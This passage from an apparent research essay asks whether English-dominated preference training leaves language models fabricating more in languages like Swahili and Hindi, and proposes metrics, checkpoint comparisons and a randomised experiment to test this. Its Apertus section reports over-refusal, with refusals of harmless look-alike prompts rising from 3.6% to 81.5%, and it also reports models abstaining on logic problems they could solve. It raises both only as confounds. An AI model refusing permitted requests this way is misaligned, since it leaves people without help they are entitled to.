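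The card also describes honesty as a core training objective and reports that training included RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It does not break down the honesty training by language.

### Missing knowledge and failed recall

A model may make more errors in Hindi because it never learnt the facts, or because it learnt them in English and cannot recall them in Hindi.

The biographies give some evidence that missing knowledge causes errors. In the study by Chataigner and colleagues, larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, and models tended to do better in languages that their developers supported. Shafayat and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate about North America and Europe in all nine languages tested. Because this gap appears in every language, it probably reflects what the training text covered. A Swahili speaker who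 asks about Tanzania therefore faces two disadvantages, one from the language and another from the subject.

Evidence for failed recall comes from prompts that differ only in language. Chataigner and colleagues asked for each biography twice, once in the target language and once in English with an instruction to answer in the target language, and checked both answers against English Wikipedia.

| Languages | Score, prompt in the target language | Score, prompt in English | Difference in points |
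|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 73.7% | 1.9 |
| High-resource | 69.3% | 70.2% | 0.9 |
| Medium-resource | 61.3% | 64.7% | 3.4 |
| Low-resource | 47.6% | 56.9% | 9.3 |

In the English row, the second prompt only adds the words "in English", so a difference of about two points can come from wording alone. The difference for low-resource languages is much larger. English prompts may have helped the models retrieve facts that they had already learned but could not retrieve from a Bengali or Swahili prompt.

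With English prompts, supported statements in the low-resource group rose from about 16 to 22 per biography, while unsupported ones fell only from about 18 to 16. This fits improved recall better than the explanation based on the hypothesis, in which an English prompt brings out caution that the model learnt from English preference data. More caution should mainly have led the models to drop doubtful statements.

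This result is harder to interpret because the researchers discarded biographies in the wrong language, and English prompts produced more of those. The remaining biographies may have been about people the models could describe more accurately. Still, the result is consistent with Srey and colleagues' finding that training a model to judge Hindi statements as it judged English ones improved its Hindi biographies.

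### Weak retrieval

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so an error may come from the sources they find. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial models with web search on 2,100 questions about that day's news. The questions came from the BBC's services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish over 14 days in February 2026. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles were not translations of English ones.

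The models answered 79.3% of the Hindi questions correctly, against 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. All six models did worst in Hindi. GPT-4o mini, the oldest and weakest, widened the gap, but without it the daily error counts still imply an accuracy of about 84% in Hindi and 92% to 95% elsewhere. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English, so the result does not show a general penalty for languages other than English.

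A typical error concerned the share of the world's merchant sailors who come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%, and the models used the English figures. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations.

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI judges sort all 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases the model found no source that was relevant enough, and in 32.7% it found a source on the right subject with different details. Together these two causes account for 71.5% of errors across all six languages. In Hindi, sources with different details accounted for 38.5% of errors, a little above the average. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

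Only part of the Hindi gap comes from the language itself. The BBC's Hindi service carried more local, transport and education stories, which were difficult for the models in every language. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared stories on the same topic. Web search results also depend on which sites a company may use. The BBC restricts automated access to its articles, and three of the six models almost never cited it.

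A model that answers from an English source is repeating that source's figure rather than inventing one, and its answer is wrong only according to the article behind the question. A more honest answer would say that the figure came from another source or that sources disagreed, but the multiple-choice format didn't allow this because it offered only one right answer and four wrong ones. The format also inflated the models' accuracy, which was 16 to 17 points lower on average in a separate one-day test without options.

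Retrieval and training are not completely separate, as Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge. The model writes the search query and chooses among the results. A tendency to search in English or favor English pages could come from post-training, and preference data might contribute to it. However, that would be a different effect from a weaker penalty for fabrication.

Good retrieval can also hide a weakness in honesty. When the researchers put subtle false premises into the questions, models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted invented facts 64% of the time. If search works better in English than in Hindi, it could hide fabrication in English but not in Hindi. Error rates would then differ even if the model were equally prone to fabricate in both languages.

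### Longer answers

Models can make more errors in longer answers, but they usually write longer answers in languages they handle well. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models wrote more in these languages and so produced more hallucinated tokens in total. Across languages, there was almost no correlation (−0.05) between answer length and the share of tokens that were hallucinated. The biographies in the other study were also longest in English.

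Answer length therefore doesn't explain the higher error rates in low-resource languages well, and it can even hide them. Because English answers are longer, English looks worse when a study counts errors per answer than when it counts errors per statement. The same problem would affect a comparison before and after preference training. If the training lengthens answers, as English DPO did in Yang and colleagues' study, the number of false statements could rise even if each statement became more reliable.

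### Errors in the measurement

Detectors and references also work better in English than in many other languages. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert one error into each of a set of correct answers and summaries in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, then tested whether a range of models could identify the type of error. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi. Human annotators also agreed less in Hindi (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in English (0.83). A study that relies on such detectors may miss real errors in Hindi or report false ones, so it could understate or overstate the gap in error rates between Hindi and English.

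Measured error rates also depend on the reference text used to check the claims. Shafayat and colleagues took biographies that people had checked and rescored them against translated Wikipedia articles from eight other languages. The new scores were further from the human scores with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic articles than with French, Spanish and German ones. Shorter articles caused larger errors, since a true statement counts as unsupported if the article leaves it out. Combining articles from several European languages nearly removed the error.

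Changing the reference can even create most of a gap in scores. The next table shows how far each group's score fell below the English score for the biographies that Chataigner and colleagues requested in the target language. The only deliberate change between the columns is that the second check used Wikipedia in the target language and did not translate the biography into English first.

| Languages | Gap to English, checked against English Wikipedia | Gap to English, checked against the language's own Wikipedia |
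|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 2.5 points | 11.8 points |
| Medium-resource | 10.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Low-resource | 24.2 points | 25.9 points |

For the high-resource languages, the gap more than quadrupled even though the models' outputs were the same. Japanese and Chinese fell behind mainly in the second check. In that check, the judge, Mistral 7B, had to process text in other languages, so its weaknesses may have contributed as much as the references did.

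English Wikipedia is not a neutral reference either. When the researchers checked Wikipedia articles against it, English articles usually scored 90% to 100%, while translated articles from other-language editions scored much lower. These may contain mistakes, but they may also include true details that English Wikipedia lacks. A model that learnt such details from Korean text would lose points for stating them. This could also account for part of the gap in the first check, although the gap of about 24 points for low-resource languages appears with either reference.

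## How to measure the part of the gap that preference data causes

A direct test of the hypothesis needs questions the model cannot answer, in English and other languages, and a way to tell how much of any difference between languages comes from preference data.

### The honesty gap

For a language L, let F_L be the share of unknown questions to which the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

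F_L = wrong answers to questions the model does not know in L / all questions it does not know in L

The honesty gap between L and English is F_L − F_en. Suppose a model doesn't know the birth years of 1,000 district officials in either English or Swahili. If it gives a wrong year for 400 of them in English and 650 in Swahili, and abstains on the rest, the gap is 0.65 − 0.40, or 25 percentage points. The birth years it does know don't affect the gap.

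A few guesses will be right by chance. These are no more honest than wrong guesses, so researchers should count them separately and avoid yes-or-no questions, where half of all guesses are right. Researchers should also include questions that the model can answer, because a model that always abstains would have an F of zero but be useless.

Some published results allow a rough estimate of F. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports results on HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark, for an open model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. The 8B version answered 71.5% of short questions about real subjects wrongly and 15.2% correctly, and declined to answer 13.3%. If it knew none of the answers it declined to give, F is 71.5 / (71.5 + 13.3), or 84%. The same calculation gives 88% for its predecessor, Apertus 1.0.

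The results are very different for questions about invented entities, where Apertus 1.0 abstained on 27.0% and Apertus 1.5 on 87.1%. A model can evidently learn to reject made-up names while still inventing facts about real people, so testing the hypothesis requires questions about real but obscure subjects.

### Finding out what a model does not know

Repeated sampling, which also measures confidence, is one way to check what the model has learnt. If ten answers about an official give eight different birth years, the model probably hasn't learnt the year. If nine of ten answers give 1949 but the records give 1952, it has probably learnt a false year. Stating that year is then an honest mistake, and the question belongs in a separate group.

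Ten tries can miss weak knowledge. A model that recalls the right year on 20% of tries will fail on all ten about 11% of the time. Preference training also tends to make models more confident, so a model whose guesses varied before training may repeat a single guess afterward.

Repeated sampling cannot show whether a model knows the answer if it abstains every time. In the logic problems of Ling and colleagues, models tended to keep choosing "Unknown" when asked again. When asked why they had abstained, they described the problem as unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although they could solve many of these problems once "Unknown" was no longer an option. Neither repeated abstention nor a model's own explanation proves that it lacks the answer.

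Researchers can get around this with a prompt that asks for a best guess and forbids abstaining. But models may follow that instruction less reliably in Swahili than in English, or before preference training than after it. If a model still declines, researchers can't tell whether it knows the answer, and dropping those questions would remove the cases in which it is most cautious.

Multiple-choice scoring doesn't depend on spelling or on how a model phrases its answer. With four options, however, random guessing is right 25% of the time. Asking each question three times with different wrong options reduces the chance of guessing right every time to 1.6%. Recognising a year is also easier than recalling it. A model may pick 1952 from a list in Swahili but be unable to produce it unprompted, so multiple choice will classify as known some questions that the model cannot answer in conversation.

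Probes are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. They don't rely on the model's own reports, but they can fail for technical reasons. Xu and colleagues describe hallucination probes that worked on Llama 3.1 8B but at first failed on Apertus 8B, because its activations grow roughly a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After the researchers corrected for this, the probe reached an AUROC of 90%. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model's activations contained no signal of its errors. A probe trained on English answers could fail on Swahili ones in the same way, so each language and checkpoint needs a separate check.

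A reasonable rule would combine these methods and count a question as unknown if the model gives no right answer in ten forced attempts and fails at least one of three multiple-choice versions. Researchers should then calculate F from new answers collected under an ordinary prompt, because reusing the answers used to sort the questions would carry the sorting errors into F.

### Questions unknown in both languages

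The questions a model cannot answer in Swahili usually differ from those it cannot answer in English. The Swahili questions include some about obscure officials, but also some about well-known people whose details the model recalls only in English. A familiar name might make the model guess more often.

Suppose a model guesses wrongly on 80% of the unknown questions about famous people and 40% of those about obscure people, in both languages. If its unknown questions in English are all about obscure people, F_en is 40%. If half of those in Swahili are about famous people and half about obscure people, F_sw is 60%. The honesty gap appears to be 20 points, although the model behaves identically in the two languages.

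Researchers can remove this difference by comparing only questions whose answers the model does not know in either language. Yao and colleagues used the opposite restriction when they compared confidence on requests that a model classified correctly in both English and another language. Comparing only unknown questions leaves out facts that a model knows in English but cannot recall in Swahili. Researchers should report F separately for questions about those facts, since Swahili speakers will ask them too.

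### Comparing checkpoints

An honesty gap in a finished model could have arisen at any stage of training. Measuring F just before and just after preference training isolates the change during that stage:

D_L = (F_L after − F_L before) − (F_en after − F_en before)

The table works through an invented example.

| | Before preference training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| F in English | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
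| F in Swahili | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Honesty gap | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 |

Here D is −0.10 − (−0.30), or 0.20. Of the final 25-point gap, 20 points arose during preference training and five already existed. The model also became more honest in Swahili, but by less than in English, so a positive D doesn't necessarily mean that Swahili speakers lost anything.

D can mislead when the starting points are far apart. In the earlier example of the rival explanation, fabrication fell from 90% to 31% in English and from 95% to 49% in Swahili, so D was 13 points even though both languages received the same penalty.

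Researchers should therefore also compare the odds of fabricating. In the table, the odds fall by a factor of 3.5 in English (from 2.33 to 0.67) but only 1.6 in Swahili (from 3 to 1.86). If the odds had fallen by a factor of 3.5 in Swahili too, F there would have ended at 46% instead of 65%. Nearly all of D in this example therefore reflects a weaker effect in Swahili rather than the different starting points.

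Even so, D measures the effect of the whole stage between the two checkpoints, including the choice of prompts, the judge and the training method, so it cannot establish that the language of the preference data was the cause. Other possible causes are that the judge could not check Swahili facts, or that the model's internal signal of what it knows is weaker in Swahili. Preference data could also have contributed to the gap even if D is zero, because a developer may have used an English-trained reward model to select the SFT examples before the first checkpoint.

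### Open models for a first test

Researchers can compare checkpoints only if the developer has released them. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate SFT, DPO and final versions of several models from the Allen Institute for AI: Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B, and OLMo 2 in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 stage by stage. It describes two lines of OLMo 3 that share a pretrained model, one tuned for conversation and one for explicit reasoning, so a comparison between stages needs checkpoints from the same line.

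Moon's English trivia results give a rough estimate of how large D could be in these models. When every question without a right answer is treated as unknown, F fell from 41% to 18% in OLMo 3 7B during preference training, but only from 88% to 85% in Tulu 3 8B. If F stayed constant in Swahili, D would be about 23 points in OLMo 3 and three in Tulu 3. Tulu 3 is therefore a poor choice for this test, because its preference training taught it very little abstention in English that could transfer to Swahili.

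| Model | Order of released stages | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | SFT, DPO, final | Simple sequence | Very small effect in English |
| OLMo 3 7B | SFT, DPO, final | Large effect in English | Weak in other languages |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final | Strong in other languages | Sharp rise in refusals |

OLMo 3's main weakness is its knowledge of other languages. Xu and colleagues report that it scored 46.4% on Global-MMLU, a set of translated knowledge questions, while Apertus 1.5 8B scored 59.4%. A test on OLMo 3 would work best in languages such as Spanish, where the model can at least understand the questions. Apertus is better suited to languages with less available text. Its first version was trained on text in over 1,000 languages, and the SFT sources for version 1.5 include 8,730 examples in African languages.

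For Apertus 1.5, the right "before" checkpoint is the one after reinforcement learning, because that stage came between SFT and DPO. Comparing the SFT and DPO versions would mistake the effects of reinforcement learning for effects of preference data. After DPO, the final version was also trained to follow a published charter of values.

Refusals are a bigger problem because a grader that counts "I can't help with that" as an admission of ignorance could mistake them for honesty. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after SFT to 81.5% in the final version, mostly during DPO. If the model refuses more readily in English than in Swahili, such a grader would make D positive for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

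Open data also let researchers check how English-heavy the preference data were. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports releasing every stage, checkpoint and data point. The preference prompts for Apertus 1.5 came from a collection released with OLMo 3, and 5,928 of the 245,898 prompts (2.4%) came from the multilingual Aya dataset. Other sources in the collection may also contain non-English prompts. Because the two models share these prompts, similar results from both would be weaker confirmation than similar results from models trained on unrelated datasets.

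Testing the pretrained versions could show whether a gap exists before SFT, although they are harder to question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) notes that such models give unstable answers to direct questions, and it put three worked examples before each prompt. In a test of honesty, those examples would affect the result, because a model is more likely to write "I don't know" if an example contains it.

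### A randomised experiment

To find out whether the language of the comparisons matters, researchers have to vary it themselves and keep everything else fixed. They could train copies of one SFT checkpoint on different versions of the same 50,000 English comparisons, with 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% replaced by translations into other languages. They would choose at random which comparisons to replace. Every version would then have the same subjects, preferred answers and number of comparisons.

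*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which presents a Hebrew language model, shows that the translation is practical. Its developers sampled 150,000 English pairs from a Tulu 3 preference dataset and translated them into Hebrew with their own 24B model. Adding the Hebrew pairs to the English ones gave an even mix of the two languages but also doubled the data. In the experiment, translations must replace English pairs so that a benefit from more data is not mistaken for a benefit from more languages.

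The researchers should also separate comparisons decided by a factual error from those about general chat. Of the 50,000 comparisons, perhaps 10,000 could be factual and 40,000 chat. The researchers would then vary the languages of each kind separately and together.

| Set of training runs | Factual pairs in other languages | Chat pairs in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0% | 0% |
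| Factual pairs varied | 10%, 25% or 50% | 0% |
| Chat pairs varied | 0% | 10%, 25% or 50% |
| Both varied | 10%, 25% or 50% | 10%, 25% or 50% |

This makes ten mixtures. If only translated chat reduces D, the model may be learning general habits of answering in other languages. If only translated factual pairs reduce it, the missing part is the penalty for fabrication.

Picking out the factual pairs requires reference answers, because an AI judge's honesty scores are not enough. Xu and colleagues had a large model rate 6.2 million answers separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The correlations between the four scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, so a high honesty score mostly reflected a high rating of the answer in general. If the starting checkpoint cannot answer a question about a date correctly in either language, "I don't have reliable information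 about this" should rank above an invented year. If it can answer correctly in both, the right year should rank above the admission, or the model will learn to abstain on everything.

Both answers in a pair should also have the same origin. If just one is a translation, as in the multilingual data of Dang and colleagues, the model may learn only to avoid text that reads like a translation.

The researchers should leave some languages out of training. The non-English comparisons could be in Spanish, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba, and the researchers could also test the model in Portuguese, Bengali and Hausa. Portuguese is close to Spanish, and Bengali is related to Hindi, but Hausa has no close relative among the training languages. If F falls as much in Hausa as in Swahili, the model has learned something from the multilingual comparisons that carries over to other languages, and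 developers would not need data in every language.

Each mixture also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and the choice of pairs to translate. In the 50% mixtures, D could shrink because the model became more honest in Swahili, or because it lost half of its English comparisons and became less honest in English. Only the improvement in Swahili would support the hypothesis, so researchers should always report F for both languages beside D. An extra English-only run on 25,000 comparisons would help to estimate the effect of losing those English comparisons.

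No one appears to have published this experiment. Dang and colleagues came closest, but they measured win rates and did not separate factual pairs from chat pairs. They also added languages as they reduced the English share, so their design cannot distinguish the effects of the two changes. *CAPO* (2025), a paper on multilingual preference training, sorts earlier research into general-purpose methods and work on reasoning, safety, text quality and translation. Its overview has no category for honesty or abstention.

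### What the results would say about each link

The experiment tests most of the chain directly, though the second link requires counting data and the third requires measuring rewards.

| Link | What to measure | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preference training penalises fabrication | F_en before and after English-only training | F_en falls | F_en stays level or rises |
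| 2. Few comparisons are in other languages | Factual comparisons per language in developers' data | Very few outside English | Thousands in each major language |
| 3. The reward signal is weaker or noisier there | Reward for admitting ignorance minus reward for inventing a fact | Smaller or more erratic lead in Swahili | Equal lead, equally consistent |
| 4. The English penalty carries over only in part | Change in the odds of fabricating after English-only training | Smaller fall in Swahili | Equal fall in both |
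| 5. The model fabricates more at equal knowledge | Honesty gap, and D at each non-English share | A gap that shrinks as the share rises, because F_sw falls | No gap, or a gap that does not respond to the share |

The kind of comparison matters for the first link. F_en might fall only when the training data include factual pairs. In that case, English preference data could discourage fabrication, but ordinary chat comparisons would not, and the scarcity of chat comparisons in Swahili would do Swahili speakers little harm.

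DPO uses no separate reward model, so testing the third link takes an extra step. Researchers could fit a reward model to each mixture and use it to score pairs of answers in every language, one that admits not knowing and one that is invented. They could then train the language model with it on Swahili prompts. If admissions outscore inventions by only a small margin in Swahili, but the margin grows with the share of Swahili comparisons, that would be evidence that the preference data affects the reward signal. If the margin is still small when 50% of comparisons are in Swahili, the cause may be the reward model's limited knowledge in Swahili.

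A split result on the fifth link is quite possible. The gap could exist before preference training, stay the same size during it and be unaffected by the data mix. The model would then fabricate more in Swahili at equal knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts, but because of pretraining or SFT. If D instead shrank from 20 to 10 points at a 10% share and no further at 50%, scarce data would explain half of the effect, and a few comparisons would be enough to remove that half.

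### How many questions and training runs

The number of questions depends on the smallest difference that researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions in each cell is approximately

n = 7.85 × (sum of F × (1 − F) over the cells) / d²

A cell is one language at one checkpoint, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. When F is near 50%, each cell contributes 0.25. Detecting a five-point honesty gap in one model involves two cells, so it takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 questions per language. Detecting a D of the same size involves four cells and takes about 3,140 questions in each, or 12,560 answers in total.

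Larger effects need far fewer questions. The 20-point D in the invented example would need only about 170 per cell. These totals count only unknown questions. If 40% of candidate questions are unknown in both languages, finding 3,140 unknown questions takes 7,850 candidates.

The formula assumes that every cell has its own questions. Asking the same questions before and after training usually reduces the number needed, because many answers will not change. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5 within each language and there is no other correlation, 1,570 questions are enough for a five-point D. A pilot study would have to measure the actual correlation. Several questions about one official provide less information than the same number about different people, since a model that guesses his birth year will probably guess his birthplace too.

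Testing a trained model on more questions measures that model more precisely, but only more training runs can show whether the same mixture would give the same result again. Suppose D varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three points. With three seeds per mixture, the difference between two mixtures would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, too large to detect a five-point effect reliably. Six seeds would reduce it to 1.7. Ten mixtures would then need 60 runs, but each run can be small. Dang and colleagues did every run on a single machine with eight GPUs, training an 8B model on up to 230,000 prompts.

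Testing many languages separately will also produce false alarms. With 50 comparisons at the 5% level, about two or three would look significant by chance. Yao and colleagues handled this by writing their analysis plan before sending the first request and naming a single main measure, the average over 50 languages. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the questions 10,000 times and applied each resample to all languages at once. For claims about individual languages, they widened the 50 intervals so that all of them would hold simultaneously with 95% probability.

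### Making the languages comparable

The test needs both questions translated from English and questions first written in the other language. Translating English questions gives every language the same items, but most will be about people English speakers write about. Questions written by Swahili speakers about Tanzania or Kenya, with human translations into English, reverse that bias. Yao and colleagues used requests written in African languages in the same way. If D appears with the translated questions but not with the native ones, awkward translation is the more likely explanation.

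Grading errors alone can create a gap. Suppose preference training works equally well in both languages, lowering F from 0.70 to 0.40 in English and from 0.75 to 0.45 in Swahili, but an AI grader marks one in five Swahili abstentions as wrong answers. Measured F in Swahili then falls from 0.80 to 0.56, a drop of 24 points instead of 30, so D is six points when it should be zero.

Native speakers should therefore check a random sample of grades in each language at each checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint produced the answer. Each language needs more than one speaker. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues hired five annotators per language to mark hallucinated text, the annotators agreed more with GPT-4's labels, on average, than with one another. Switching to a different AI grader is a useful but limited check, because two graders can share the same weakness in Swahili. When Xu and colleagues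 switched graders, their HalluLens rates changed by at most two points.

A model can abstain by writing "sijui" (Swahili for "I don't know"), saying that records from the period are incomplete, or suggesting that the user ask the district office. A list of English phrases would miss all three. Graders need written categories for abstentions, plain wrong answers, hedged wrong answers and safety refusals. "Probably 1952" is a wrong answer under the definition of F, but it is more honest than a plain "1952". Reporting F twice, with hedged wrong answers counted first as wrong and then as abstentions, would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

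Models sometimes reply in English to a Swahili question, and preference training can change how often they do so. Discarding these replies would therefore mean comparing checkpoints on different sets of questions. It is safer to grade them like any other answer, report how many there were, and publish a second analysis without them. If the model abstains mainly in its English replies, it has not learnt to abstain in Swahili, even if F_sw has fallen.

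Length affects the result as well. F covers only one fact per question, so a model could admit that it doesn't know the official's birth year and then invent his career. Counting all false claims in a sample of answers would catch this, and also counting them per 100 claims would show whether a model invents more often or just writes more. The limit on answer length must also be generous. Xu and colleagues warn that tight limits cut off the answers of post-trained models. Swahili text usually takes more tokens than English, so the same limit would cut off more Swahili answers before the model gave the year or admitted not knowing it.
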